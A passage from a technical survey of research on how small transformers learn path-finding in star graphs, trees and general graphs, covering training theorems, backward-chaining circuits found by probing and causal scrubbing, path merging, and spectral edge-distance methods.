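The last column adds $\mathcal{L}_{1b}$, the loss for predicting the goal after the intermediate node has replaced the start at position 10. Next-token prediction also trains on this loss, but the proof of Theorem 3 omits it. The loss's target is one place back, so including it strengthens the push on $w(1)$, even with the proof's way of averaging.

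Multi-token prediction still gives a much stronger and more specific signal on these numbers, although next-token prediction does not initially push against attending one place back. Under next-token prediction, each position's attention to itself grows faster than its attention one place back, so the gradient does not single out the preceding position. The second output head's loss raises $w(1)$ at a rate of 0.4 and no other distance faster than 0.025. With all three losses combined using Huang and colleagues' weights, the initial rate is about 0.23 for $w(1)$ and at most 0.02 for any other distance.

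The initial gradient also cannot show where training will end, because layer 2 starts to change immediately and its new attention alters the gradient that reaches layer 1. The next-token model in the experiments did not develop the pointer, but Theorem 3 does not explain why.

### What Theorem 2 leaves open

Theorem 2 fixes layer 1's content weights at zero, although their gradient is not zero. The start node is never the goal, so $\mathcal{L}_2$ also trains position 10 to attend less to other copies of its own token. This effect is small at first, with a rate of −0.03 for each node's match with itself, compared with 0.4 for $w(1)$. The theorem does not show whether the effect stays small.

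Training the phases separately is a more serious restriction because neither phase includes $\mathcal{L}_{1b}$. This loss initially helps the pointer form but pushes the weights away from the finished circuit. Theorem 2 proves that the circuit forms under this schedule, but the experiments use all the losses together.

The graph size also matters because phase one relies on the second future token being the goal. On longer arms, as in the eight-layer experiment, that token is another intermediate node with no fixed place. Layer 1 therefore cannot learn to fetch it by position, and phase one has no obvious counterpart. Huang and colleagues list deeper models, general graphs and rates of convergence as open problems.

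### Multi-token prediction with the graph in the weights

In the earlier paper *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2025) show another way an extra target can carry information backward from the goal. They train models on many paths through one fixed graph. The prompt contains only the start and the goal, so the model has to store the edges in its weights.

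Their simplified transformer has one layer, and they fix its attention on the goal by hand. The score for moving from the current node *i* to node *k*, when the goal is *j*, is

$$W^M_{(i,k)} + W^V_{(j,k)}.$$

The first matrix learns which nodes are neighbours, and the second learns which nodes can reach the goal. A third matrix, $W^T$, turns scores for the next node into scores for the node after it.

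Next-token prediction stores in $W^V$ only the connections that appear in training paths. If the data include a path from A to B and another from B to C, but none from A to C, the model does not learn that A can reach C. Two-token prediction can learn some of these missing connections. Suppose a training path to goal 9 begins 1, 2, 3, and the graph also has an edge 5→3, but no training path to 9 passes through 5. At node 1, the second target is 3. If the model gives 3 too little probability, gradient descent can raise it by raising the score of any node that leads to 3, including 5. It therefore increases $W^V_{(9,5)}$, which correctly records that 5 can reach 9.

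This extends the model's knowledge one edge back from a node already known to reach the goal. But the extension happens during training, and the finished model only looks up the result, so Zhong and colleagues do not show that a model learns to search backward through a graph in its prompt. They also build in the attention to the goal, which Huang and colleagues try to explain with their proof.

The same update has the harmful side effect of raising $W^M_{(1,5)}$, as if there were an edge from 1 to 5. To measure both effects, Zhong and colleagues trained the simplified model on a 100-node graph with $W^T$ fixed to the true edges. In $W^V$, the average weight was 0.63 for connections seen in training, 0.34 for new ones that the model can learn according to their theory, and −0.01 for the rest. In $W^M$, the average was 1.90 for true edges and 0.16 for the predicted false ones.

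The two theorems give only the signs of individual contributions to the gradient. One context's contribution raises a weight if the model underestimates the probability of the correct second token, but other contexts may lower the same weight. The theorems do not prove that training converges or that multi-token prediction produces a better model.

Zhong and colleagues got mixed results with the independent output heads that Huang and colleagues analyse. One test used random 100-node graphs, with start and goal pairs that require the model to join two edges to a path seen in training. Accuracy was 63.8% with next-token prediction, 66.4% with two-token prediction and 62.2% with three-token prediction. On Blocksworld, a planning task about rearranging stacked blocks, two-token prediction with independent heads did worse than next-token prediction at all five training set sizes.

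They obtained larger gains by changing how the model predicts the second token than by adding the extra target alone. During training, they supplied the true next node to the part of the network that makes this prediction, and they replaced the linear map $W^T$ with a small transformer. With the largest training set, the best version raised Blocksworld accuracy from 77.9% to 85.7%.

### Learning a backward path from examples

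A proof can cover arms of any length if the training data already contain the backward path. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies a one-layer transformer that receives a tree and writes the path from the goal to the root. The transformer does not need a previous-token head because each edge is a single input vector containing both the parent and the child.

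At each step, the model searches for the edge whose child is the current node and writes out that edge. That edge's parent becomes the current node, and the process repeats until the model reaches the root. The trainable matrix only has to match each node with itself, as layer 2 does in the reverse reasoning circuit. Unlike that circuit, this model writes down each intermediate node before looking for the next one.

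Yang and colleagues prove that gradient descent from zero weights learns this matching rule. They train on perfect binary trees, in which every node above the bottom level has two children. The number of training steps needed to reach an error of ε grows roughly as 1/ε. A sufficiently trained model also works on trees with other shapes and path lengths, as long as their node labels appeared in training.

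The result also extends to paths from the root to the goal. The model first writes the backward path and then reverses it, which takes two attention heads. One head finds the next edge, and the other tracks whether the model is going up or down. When the first head reaches the root, the second changes direction. On the way down, the first head looks only among the edges that the model has already written, so it does not have to choose between branches.

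Both proofs rely on training examples that write out the backward path. They use teacher forcing and measure squared error between vectors instead of the usual loss on token probabilities. The result is consistent with Bachmann and Nagarajan's finding that transformers can learn the reversed star-graph task, and shows that repeated backward lookups are easy to learn when each one has its own target. It does not explain how a model could discover this method when trained on forward paths, or carry out the steps internally before writing its first token.

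### Learning depth-first search

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) moves beyond trees and star graphs to any directed graph, including graphs with cycles and several routes into a node. Its models use depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end and then returns to try another.

Ma and Sojoudi prove that when the prompt lists the two ends of each edge as separate tokens, a one-layer transformer needs a size proportional to the square of the number of nodes to find a node's next child in a dense graph. Size here means heads times vector length times numerical precision. A two-layer transformer needs a size only slightly more than proportional to the number of nodes. Yang and colleagues' model needs only one layer because its input already joins the two ends of each edge.

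The first layer in the two-layer model copies information from the preceding token, as in the reverse reasoning circuit, but the second layer uses it in the opposite direction. One head attends to edges whose source is the current node and promotes their targets, except for nodes already visited. This resembles induction with an added record of past moves. Another head promotes a return to the node the search came from. The goal determines when the search stops but does not affect the choice between unexplored children.

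In their learning proof, Theorem 4.2, Ma and Sojoudi fix the first layer and train only the matrices that control attention in the second. Each training example gives the correct moves, including moves back, on a relabelled version of one graph. Under gradient flow from small initial weights, the second layer learns to prefer an unexplored child and to go back only when none remains. They prove that this rule works on every directed graph with the same number of nodes, and provide computer-checked proofs for all their theoretical results.

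An experiment with 16-node graphs tested the learned rule on 64,325 search states from 300 random graphs. The rule eventually chose a valid move in every state, and the error fell at the rates the theorem predicts. But as in the work of Yang and colleagues, the training examples demonstrate the search itself, so the result does not show which algorithm a model would learn from correct paths alone.

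Deeper versions can look ahead before they move. For *k* ≥ 3 layers, Theorem 3.8 constructs a transformer that checks whether the goal is within

$$L = 1 + 2^{k-3}$$

steps of the current node, and chooses a child on a sufficiently short route if there is one. After the third layer, each additional layer doubles the distance that the model can cover from each edge, by combining the sets of nodes reachable from neighbouring edges. On the five-arm graph with the path 49, 63, 31, 73, 18, the goal is four steps from the start. Four layers can look only three steps ahead, but five layers can look five steps ahead and choose 63 immediately.

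On long paths, this doubling needs far fewer layers than taking one backward step per layer. But the construction gathers information forward along the edges and uses attention without a causal mask. Ma and Sojoudi prove that weights for this look-ahead exist, though their training theorem covers only the two-layer search, which does not look ahead.

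## Causal tests in a transformer that climbs trees

Brinkmann and colleagues found that a six-layer transformer trained on binary trees had learned to search backward from the goal over several layers. The model was trained to predict the next token in forward paths, and its training data contained no examples of backward search. The researchers worked out much of its algorithm, then tested their account by swapping activations inside the model. Their study is the earliest detailed causal account of backward search in a path-finding transformer, but it covers only one small model.

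### From a hackathon to a paper

*Interpreting Planning in Transformers* (Sheshadri, Levoso et al., 2023), which began at an Apart Research hackathon, studies two six-layer transformers trained to find shortest paths in 16-node graphs. One had a single attention head per layer and was trained on trees. The other had four heads per layer and was trained on strongly connected graphs, where every node can reach every other and several routes may lead to the goal. The attention maps of both models showed the first layer copying the goal to the positions where the model writes the path, the second attending to an edge ending at the goal, and the third attending to an edge one step further back.

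In the researchers' tree example, the goal was node 4. The second layer attended to the edge 0→4 and the third to 3→0. The pattern was less clear in the fourth layer, where the head attended to 1→3, as a backward search would, but also to 5→6, two edges further up the same path. The researchers suspected that this head covered several edges at once, and they could not explain the last two layers.

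They also used activation patching. If inserting an activation from one input moves the output on another input toward the first input's answer, the model uses information in that activation. The usual measure compares the logits, or scores before the softmax, of the two answers *r* and *r′*:

$$LD(r, r') = \mathrm{Logit}(r) - \mathrm{Logit}(r').$$

Sheshadri and colleagues used two prompts with the same tree but different goals, and measured the logits at the first node where the two paths diverge. Patching the goal's position had a large effect before the first layer and little effect after it, because that layer had already copied the goal elsewhere. Patching the position of the current node also had a large effect. The attention map had suggested that the model copies the goal this way, and patching showed that the answer depends on it.

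Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues presented a fuller analysis, *Backward Chaining Circuits in a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Reasoning Task*, at a workshop on trustworthy language models. A 2024 LessWrong post by abhayesian, *Finding Backward Chaining Circuits in Transformers Trained on Tree Search*, then summarised the paper for a wider audience.

### The task and the model

Each prompt lists the 15 edges of a random 16-node binary tree in shuffled order, followed by the goal leaf and the root. The model has to write the path from the root to the goal. Each edge takes three tokens, one each for the source, the target and a separator, so the list fills 45 tokens.

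The model has six layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters. Brinkmann and colleagues trained it with next-token prediction on 150,000 trees. On 15,000 new trees, it wrote the entire path correctly 99.7% of the time.

Memorisation cannot explain this accuracy, because there are about 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> possible labelled trees, far more than the model saw. The formula Brinkmann and colleagues give produces a higher count, about 2 × 10<sup>20</sup>, because it counts different orders of the same children separately and doesn't limit a node to two children.

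### One level per layer

The model mainly uses backward chaining, repeatedly stepping from a node to its predecessor. Layer 1 joins the two nodes of each edge and copies the goal into the position that predicts the next node. From layer 2 on, deduction heads climb the tree one edge per layer.

The paper illustrates this with a small tree whose edge list is 2→1, 3→2, 0→4, 0→3. The goal is 1 and the root is 0, so the correct path is 0, 3, 2, 1. At the root, the model has to choose between 3 and 4. A full climb from the goal would run as follows:

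| Layer | What the last position attends to | Node it copies | Edges above the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The goal in the query | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | The edge 2→1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | The edge 3→2 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | The edge 0→3 | 0 | 3 |

After layer 3, the last position has the correct answer, 3. The reverse reasoning circuit would have stopped at 2, after the second layer.

Besides climbing the tree from the goal, the model has to work out which node on the route comes directly after the current one. Once it has written 3, for example, it has to predict 2, but the climb still passes through 2, 3 and 0.

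Sheshadri and colleagues suggested that the feed-forward networks determine when the search stops. In their attention maps, the goal's position attended to itself in layer 2, the position one edge above it did so in layer 3, and the position two edges above it did so in layer 4. Each position stopped climbing one layer after the search reached its own node. Brinkmann and colleagues reported the same behaviour in their model. If the root is four edges above the goal, the search reaches it in layer 5, and the head in layer 6 no longer acts as a deduction head. Neither study isolated the components that determine when to stop.

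With six layers, the model can climb at most five edges, because layer 1 only fetches the goal. On a path of five edges, the answer is four edges above the goal, so layer 5 finds it and layer 6 can reach the current node.

### What the probes found

A linear probe tests whether an activation contains a given piece of information. Researchers train a simple classifier to predict the information from the activation alone, then test it on new examples. Brinkmann and colleagues used logistic regression, with 8,000 examples for training and another 8,000 for testing. They report F1 scores, which combine the fraction of the classifier's positive answers that are correct with the fraction of true cases it finds. A perfect score is 1.

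| Information | Position | F1 before layer 1 | F1 after layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both nodes of an edge | Source node | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Both nodes of an edge | Target node | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| The goal | Path position | 0.03 | 1.00 |

The complete edge appears only at its target node because of the causal mask. These scores confirm that layer 1 copies the information needed for backward chaining, which an attention map alone could not show.

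Brinkmann and colleagues also tracked the prediction from layer to layer with a variant of the tuned lens. They replaced the remaining layers with a linear map, trained it to predict the next node, and drew its best guesses on the tree for paths of 5, 8, 10 and 13 edges.

Both methods are correlational. They show that someone could read the information from an activation, which leaves open whether the model's later layers do.

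### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing tests a claim about what an activation represents. If the claim is right, an activation from another input that represents the same thing should work equally well. The experimenter makes this swap and measures how much of the model's performance survives:

$$L_{CS} = \frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{random}}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{model}}$ is the model's normal loss, $L_{\text{scrubbed}}$ is its loss after the swap, and $L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss of a model that gives every token the same probability. A score of 100% means the swap did not increase the loss, and 0% means the model does no better than uniform guessing. The score falls below zero when the swap makes the model confidently wrong.

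Brinkmann and colleagues claimed that the head in layer ℓ writes the node ℓ − 1 edges above the goal. In the small tree, the head in layer 3 should therefore write node 3. An experimenter could test this with a second tree in which node 3 is also two edges above the goal, but the goal, the node between them and the order of the edges differ. Replacing layer 3's output on the first tree with its output on the second should not cause errors. The swap would cause errors if the head also passed on something specific to its own tree that the model needed, such as an edge's position in the list.

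The swaps preserved close to 100% of performance on paths of up to five edges. On longer paths, the heads in the first four layers still mostly behaved as described, but swapping the outputs of the last two heads produced confident wrong answers, so those two heads do something else on these paths.

This is much stronger evidence than an attention map that follows one edge after another. It tests what each head writes, and whether replacing everything else about the original tree matters. But a high score can also mean that the model does not use a head's output at all. On a path of two edges, the answer is one edge above the goal and layer 2 has already found it, so a harmless swap in layer 5 provides little evidence about deduction heads. The test is informative when the path is long enough to need the layer in question. A useful control would insert an output that represents a different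 node, which should change the answer if the model relies on that head.

### Partial paths in spare positions

A 16-node tree can have paths much longer than five edges, and the model solves most of them, partly by running several climbs at once. Brinkmann and colleagues found that some positions in the edge list, which they call register tokens, act as working memory. These positions hold separators, or source nodes that the model has already copied elsewhere, so overwriting them loses no information.

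In layer 1, each register position copies a node from the list to use as a subgoal. The deduction heads then climb from that node in the same way they climb from the real goal at the last position. In the final layers, the last position collects the partial paths and joins those that overlap.

One tree in the published paper has a path of ten edges: 12, 10, 0, 8, 1, 5, 11, 7, 4, 13, 15. The root, 12, has two children, 10 and 14. Suppose that one register position starts from 7 and another from 1. After four layers, the three climbs would contain:

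| Position | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last position | 15 | 13 | 4 | 7 |
| One register position | 7 | 11 | 5 | 1 |
| Another register position | 1 | 8 | 0 | 10 |

The last position has reached node 7, where the second climb begins, and the second climb ends at node 1, where the third begins. Layers 5 and 6 could then join the climbs and find node 10, the correct next node, although it is nine edges above the goal.

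The model cannot choose its subgoals to suit the problem, because the register positions come before the goal and the causal mask prevents them from attending to it. Across 1,000 trees, each register position usually attended to the same node. Position 36, for example, mostly attended to node 6, but attended to another node if 6 had not yet appeared as a source or was a leaf and so had no source token. Brinkmann and colleagues traced these preferences to the weights of layer 1, where the query from each register position matches the key of a particular source token. Because the nodes are labeled randomly, a fixed preference amounts to starting from a random place in the tree.

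Brinkmann and colleagues used the attention patterns to work out which partial path each of these positions should contain. They then trained a probe to predict that path from the position's activation after layer 4, and it reached an F1 score of 92.82 out of 100. Because the labels came from attention patterns, this result confirms that the position encodes the nodes those patterns suggested, but not that the model uses them.

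Brinkmann and colleagues tested that dependence by patching. They replaced the activations at the register positions after layer 4 with activations from other trees, in ten runs of 1,000 samples each, and measured the effect at nodes with more than one child, where more than one next step was possible. The swap had no effect on paths of up to four edges and very little at five, but a significant effect on longer ones. This is consistent with the limit of the main climb, beyond which the model should start to depend on the register positions.

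The patching shows that the model relies on these positions for long paths. But patching replaces everything stored there, so the claim that the model uses the partial paths also depends on the probe. Inserting a chosen partial path and checking whether the model's answer follows it would test this claim directly.

### A shortcut for long paths

The partial paths do not fully explain the predictions on long paths. Brinkmann and colleagues found that the heads in the last two layers also implement a one-step look-ahead, which favours children of the current node that have children of their own. These heads attend to the target of every edge except those that leave the current node, with three effects:

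- Each edge they attend to lowers the score of its target.
- Each edge they attend to raises the score of its source.
- Each node already on the path lowers its own score.

In the small tree, the model is at 0, so the heads ignore 0→4 and 0→3. The edge 2→1 lowers the score of 1 and raises the score of 2, while 3→2 lowers the score of 2 and raises the score of 3. If all these changes are the same size, 3 ends up with the highest score and 1 with the lowest, while the scores of 2 and 4 end up unchanged. The model correctly chooses 3 without using the goal.

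The shortcut works because an incorrect child is often a leaf, especially when the path is long. A path of 13 edges uses 14 of the 16 nodes, which leaves two for side branches. The shortcut would fail on a star graph with equal arms of more than one edge, where every child of the root has a child of its own.

Probes for the current node's children scored 0 after layer 4, 47.88 after layer 5 and 98.20 after layer 6. Brinkmann and colleagues then repeated the causal scrubbing but left the target and register positions out of the swaps in the last two layers. The model kept most of its performance at every path length. This shows that the heads depend on information from those positions. The repeated experiment is a weaker test of the three effects, because it no longer disturbed the activations that should produce them.

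### Edge order

The model reaches its 99.7% accuracy on shuffled edge lists, but Brinkmann and colleagues limit their analysis to lists in backward order, which start with the leaves and end with the edges from the root. They report preliminary signs that other orders lead to similar mechanisms with different register positions. The published version also shows attention maps for five shuffled lists, where the model again climbs from the goal and from several subgoals.

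The restriction matters because the hackathon study found another process that depends on the order. There, the target of the edge 14→10 attended to the target of 7→14, and in the next layer to the target of 8→7. The position of node 10 could therefore collect its ancestors before the model reached the query. Sheshadri and colleagues call this edge backtracking, and their patching experiments suggested that layer 5 passed the results to the path positions.

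Edge backtracking requires the higher edge to come first in the list, because the causal mask prevents an edge's tokens from attending to later edges. In backward order the higher edge always comes later, so edge backtracking cannot occur. In a random shuffle, each pair of neighbouring edges has an even chance of being in the right order. The hackathon model still found its paths when the order ruled out edge backtracking, so it did not need edge backtracking in those cases. But the causal tests on backward lists cannot show how much edge backtracking contributes to the later model's performance on ordinary lists.

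The tests also don't show how typical the algorithm is. Brinkmann and colleagues examined one trained network, and they cite evidence that small changes in settings or initial weights can produce different algorithms. The task was also easier because each node had separate source and target tokens instead of a single token. After layer 2, the feed-forward networks made the weights intractable to read directly, so the evidence for how the later deduction heads work comes mainly from causal scrubbing.

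### Why next-token prediction succeeded on trees

Models trained with next-token prediction failed to learn star graphs with paths of five or more nodes, while the tree model learned much longer paths under the same objective. One likely reason is that a path with several branching points has more hard tokens to learn from. This may also apply to the binary trees of Huang and colleagues.

In Brinkmann and colleagues' example prompt, the path is 10, 3, 1, 15, 9. Nodes 10 and 3 each have two children. Choosing the right child at 10 takes three backward steps from the goal, and at 3 it takes two. Other trees branch directly above the goal, where the model only has to recognise the goal among the children. Training therefore rewards a search of zero steps, then one step, and so on.

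This explanation combines two advantages, more hard tokens and a wider range of search depths. They are difficult to separate because two branching points on the same path are always at different distances from the goal. Xu and colleagues emphasise the range of depths. They argue that each extra level requires only one more repetition of the same step, so a model that has learned the shallow cases can extend its method to deeper ones. They trained their own models on one depth at a time to remove this advantage.

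They also showed that the small transformer's architecture allows a deeper search than the two backward steps it learned this way. They first trained the model to write out the backward steps, then gradually removed those steps from the training. The model learned to solve two-arm graphs with seven-node paths, which require five steps, so its earlier difficulty was at least partly in discovering the method.

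Frydenlund's experiments come closest to separating the two advantages. Two of the changes that made small star graphs learnable were mixing arm lengths and choosing query nodes at random. Both still leave only one hard token per path, so a range of depths can be enough for the model to learn the task. Varying the number of arms in training did not seem to help.

Adding branches was less reliable. Frydenlund trained models on two kinds of tree and tested them on stars. In "split trees", a node whose subtree contains the goal has at most two children, and every other node has at most one. Training on split trees made the task learnable. Training mostly failed on trees that could branch more widely, even though they also contain smaller versions of the search.

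Frydenlund suggests that the training targets caused the failure. The models had to write out the other branches before the one with the goal, and in the wider trees several children could correctly come next. Training spread the probability evenly among them, which is close to the guessing that the researchers wanted to prevent. The trees of Brinkmann and colleagues avoid this problem because only one child is ever correct. Their model also writes only the path to the goal, unlike the models trained on the split trees.

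In each of the five shuffled examples in the published paper, only the root has two children, so the tree is a star graph with two arms of unequal length. If the training trees were a uniform sample, only about one in 2,000 would have this shape. The attention maps show the model climbing these arms with a method it must have learned largely from other trees. Brinkmann and colleagues do not report the model's accuracy on star graphs as a group, and the look-ahead could help whenever the wrong arm has only one edge.

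None of these studies changes the tree model's training data to find out what the model needed from it. A direct test would train the same architecture on two-arm stars with 16 nodes and arms of random length. Each path would then have at most one hard token, but the depth would vary as it does in the trees. If the model succeeded, that would show that additional hard tokens were unnecessary, while failure would suggest that they matter at this scale. Frydenlund's results suggest that it would succeed on small graphs, but it is still unknown why a model needs the smaller problems to learn the search.

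## Other algorithms found in path-finding transformers

Other transformers find paths without tracing back from the goal one edge at a time. Researchers have reverse-engineered models that build up sets of connected nodes throughout the graph, compare distances between edges, or gather the edges of a path into one position. Most of these models work on graphs where a node can have several predecessors. In stars and trees, each node has at most one, which favours backward search.

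### Merging sets of reachable nodes

Saparov and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer on directed graphs without cycles. The model has one attention head per layer and no causal mask. It receives a start node and a goal node and predicts the next node on a path between them.

They measure a graph's difficulty by its lookahead, which is the length of the correct path or the longest competing branch, whichever is shorter. Their "balanced" training graphs have up to 41 nodes, and every lookahead from 1 to 20 is equally common. After training on them, the model chose a correct next node at least 96% of the time at every lookahead.

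"Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search" proposes that the model uses path merging. Each node's position stores a set of nodes reachable from it, and each layer extends that set by adding the set stored at one of the nodes already in it. In one of the paper's examples, the edges are 8→3, 3→6, 8→4, 4→1 and 2→3, the start is 8 and the goal is 6. After one layer, the set at 3 can be {3, 6} and the set at 4 can be {4, 1}. Only the set at 3 contains the goal, so the model should move to 3. If position 8 copies the set at position 3 in the next layer, its set will also contain the goal.

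Merging saves layers on longer paths. The ten-edge path from the tree model was 12, 10, 0, 8, 1, 5, 11, 7, 4, 13, 15. If every node always merges with the furthest node in its set, the set at node 10 grows as follows:

| Layer | Node it merges with | Nodes added | Reach in edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 1, 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 11, 7, 4, 13 | 8 |
| 5 | 13 | 15 | 9 |

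The reach doubles with each layer until the path ends. A single climb from the goal would need one layer to fetch 15 and nine more to get to 10. The tree model also joins partial paths, but only at a few spare positions.

### Reconstructing the computation

To find out whether the model merges paths, Saparov and colleagues reconstructed its computation separately for each input:

1. They ran the model and recorded its attention weights and its answer.
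2. In the last layer, they set each attention weight at the final position to zero, then to a large value. They marked a weight as important if either change lowered the answer's score by more than a threshold.
3. In the earlier layers, they changed each weight in the same way and looked for effects on the answer or on the important weights in the last layer.
4. To find out what each important attention step depended on, they replaced one node number in the input with an unused number, or blanked out one position label. If the match between query and key changed, the vectors carried information about that node or position.
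5. They linked these steps from the input to the answer and discarded any that did not contribute to it.

They counted an example as explained if an unbroken chain of merges connected every node on the correct path to the final position. They tested 100 examples at each lookahead. The table compares the share of examples explained with the model's accuracy, both in percent. The "random" training graphs almost never have a lookahead above 4.

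| Training graphs | Correct, lookahead 5 | Explained, lookahead 5 | Correct, lookahead 19 | Explained, lookahead 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, lookahead up to 20 | 100 | 98 | 98 | 92 |
| Balanced, lookahead up to 12 | 100 | 98 | 50 | 84 |
| Random | 26 | 88 | 52 | 67 |
| None (untrained model) | – | 0 | – | 0 |

Path merging explains between 92% and 99% of examples at every lookahead in the model trained on the full balanced set. It explains no more than 5% in the untrained model, so the method does not simply find merges in any network.

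However, the model can still answer an explained example incorrectly. At lookahead 5, the method explains 88% of examples for the model trained on random graphs, but the model answers only 26% correctly. So in well over half of the examples, the model must gather information from the whole path and still choose the wrong node. The merges may be incomplete, or something else may determine the answer.

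The method also provides little evidence that the model merges sets at every node in parallel, as Saparov and colleagues propose. The test for whether an example is explained covers only nodes on the correct path, and the last step of the reconstruction removes merges that do not affect the answer.

Path merging can run forward, with each position storing the nodes reachable from it, or backward, with each position storing the nodes that can reach it. In the small example, backward merging would give node 6 the set {6, 3} and then {6, 3, 8, 2}, which contains the start. Saparov and colleagues do not specify the direction. Their fourth step could help determine it, because it identifies which nodes each vector carries information about. Merging runs forward if the vector at a node in the middle of the path mostly carries information about later nodes, and backward if it mostly carries information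 about earlier ones.

Path merging and backward chaining make different predictions about depth. The tree model's single climb covers at most five edges, but this model, which also has six layers, was 97% accurate at lookahead 20. A single climb therefore can't be the full explanation, though the model could make several backward climbs and join them later. The two algorithms also differ in how they depend on the goal. If the sets run forward and cover the whole graph, changing the goal should not change them, whereas a backward climb would visit different nodes. Saparov and colleagues do not report this test.

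### Distances between edges

In *Spectral Journey* (2025), Cohen, Gromov and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to write shortest paths in undirected graphs of 3 to 10 nodes. They used about a million training examples, tested on graphs not in the training set, and shuffled the edges and node numbers each time. The models have a causal mask and predict one token at a time. A marker token follows each edge in the prompt, so its position can store information about that edge.

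In the second layer, one attention head attends to edges at the current node and another attends to edges at the goal. In the model with four heads, the first head gave edges at the current node an average normalised weight of 0.75, compared with 0.03 for other edges. The second gave edges at the goal an average of 0.87, compared with 0.04 for other edges.

Cohen and colleagues propose that this model compares the edges at the current node with the edges at the goal, instead of stepping from one node to the next. In their account, the first layer places the edges in a space where edges that are close in the graph have similar coordinates. The model then chooses the edge at the current node that is closest to any edge at the goal. An attention map of the second head would still look much like the second step of the reverse reasoning circuit, which also attends to the goal's edge.

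They relate these coordinates to spectral graph theory, which describes a graph through the eigenvectors of a matrix. They start from the line graph, which has one node for every edge of the original graph and joins two of these nodes when the original edges share an endpoint. If $A$ records which nodes of the line graph are joined and the diagonal matrix $D$ records how many neighbours each has, the normalised Laplacian is

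$$\bar{L} = D^{-1/2}(D-A)D^{-1/2}.$$

Its eigenvectors with the smallest non-zero eigenvalues tend to change slowly across the graph, so they can serve as coordinates. The ten-token graph shows how this works. Without directions, its edges form the line 2–7–3–6–0, and the first such eigenvector gives each edge one coordinate:

| Edge | 2–7 | 7–3 | 3–6 | 6–0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate | 0.58 | 0.41 | −0.41 | −0.58 |

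The start is 3 and the goal is 0, and the only edge at the goal is 6–0. The edge 7–3 is 0.99 away from 6–0 and the edge 3–6 is 0.17 away, so the method moves to 6. It makes this choice in one comparison, without stepping through the nodes in between. The distance between two edges is the same in both directions, so the comparison runs neither forward nor backward, although the model writes the path forward.

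Cohen and colleagues compared distances between edges in the model's first-layer output with distances in the spectral coordinates. For the models with one, two and four heads, the two sets of distances had a cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93. They then wrote an algorithm, Spectral Line Navigation, that uses the spectral coordinates directly. It found the shortest path in 99.32% of test cases, compared with 99.42% for the transformer.

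These figures show that the method could work, but they are weaker evidence that the model uses it. The model's distances are averages over 100 shuffled versions of each graph, because the causal mask hides later edges from earlier ones, but on any one prompt the model has only one version. The algorithm needed just one eigenvector for about 80% of graphs. For the others, Cohen and colleagues used as many as it took to find the shortest path, but the transformer would have to choose the number without already having that path. Also, any two methods that are each right more than 99% of the time will nearly always agree.

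This method also needs fewer layers than the tree model's climb to handle longer paths. With two layers, the climb would reach only one edge above the goal, but these two-layer models were accurate on paths of every length in the test set. They also learned paths of three, four and more nodes at about the same time, whereas a model that added one step at a time would probably learn shorter paths first.

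Cohen and colleagues tested a prediction about model width, the number of entries in each position's vector. A graph with 10 nodes has at most 45 edges, so they expected a model to need more than 45 entries to represent the whole Laplacian. Models with 64 or more entries learned the task. A model with 32 learned it only when they limited the graphs to 15 or 25 edges, and failed at 35. This fits the spectral account, but other methods that track many edges might also need more width.

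Comparing the transformer's errors with those of the spectral algorithm would be more informative. Steinerberger (2020), in *A Spectral Approach to the Shortest Path Problem*, studied an earlier method that uses the Laplacian of the graph itself. In one graph, its paths were on average only 0.08 steps too long, but for one pair of nodes it took 22 steps instead of 17. If the transformer and the spectral algorithm made the same mistakes on graphs like this, that would be strong evidence for a shared method. Cohen and colleagues do not report this comparison, and they did not alter the edge vectors to see whether the model's choices changed. They do report that the models make more errors when many paths are almost as short as the best one, which is what we would expect if the models used an approximate distance.

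### Distances stored in the weights

A model can also learn distances in a graph that never appears in its prompt. In *Towards an Understanding of Stepwise Inference in Transformers*, Khona, Okawa and colleagues (2024) studied a one-layer transformer that finds paths in a directed graph. The model attends to the current node and the goal. Possible next nodes that are closer to the goal in the graph tend to have embeddings that better match the goal's embedding.

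*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* applies this idea to star graphs. The researchers trained models on one very large star, giving them every edge as a separate example and the full paths to only some of its leaves. With next-token prediction, the models learned to write the paths to the remaining leaves, although the same objective fails on much smaller stars given in the prompt. The embeddings reflected distances across the whole graph, even between nodes that never appeared together in training. The researchers argue that this turns a long chain of look-ups into a single step. A model therefore does not have to search backward to find a path in a star graph.

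The models were trained on the same graph throughout, and on large graphs they needed examples of each edge in both directions. This was therefore not a controlled comparison of graphs stored in the weights with graphs given in the prompt.

### Merging edge tokens

In *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing*, Dai, Lo and colleagues (2025) studied five-layer transformers that find shortest paths. Circuit tracing approximates a model's feed-forward networks with transcoders, which have only a few units active at a time. Researchers can then estimate how each active unit contributes to later ones and to the answer, and draw the strongest connections as a graph.

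In one example, the path is 4, 5, 7 and the model has to predict 5. In the trace, the model combines the edges (4, 5) and (5, 7). Dai and colleagues call this token merging and also found it in related tasks. When the nodes also had letter labels, 94% of the tokens in the traces were relevant to the answer, and more than 80% of the merges happened in layer 3.

This resembles path merging, but the evidence for the order of the search is weaker. The two edges meet at node 5, so the model could have started from either end. On a path this short, backward chaining would also use the edge (5, 7), because it leads directly to the answer. A longer path could distinguish the methods. With backward chaining, edges near the goal should enter the trace in earlier layers than edges near the start, while a forward search would reverse that order. If the model merges edges throughout the graph, it should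 also combine edges on wrong branches. Dai and colleagues report which layers contain merges but do not test the order of edges along a path.

Graph density, the share of possible edges that are present, affects when edges merge. At a density of 0.4, many of the relevant edges merged in layers 1 and 2. At 0.6, merging depended more on layer 3. This experiment does not show that density changes the algorithm.

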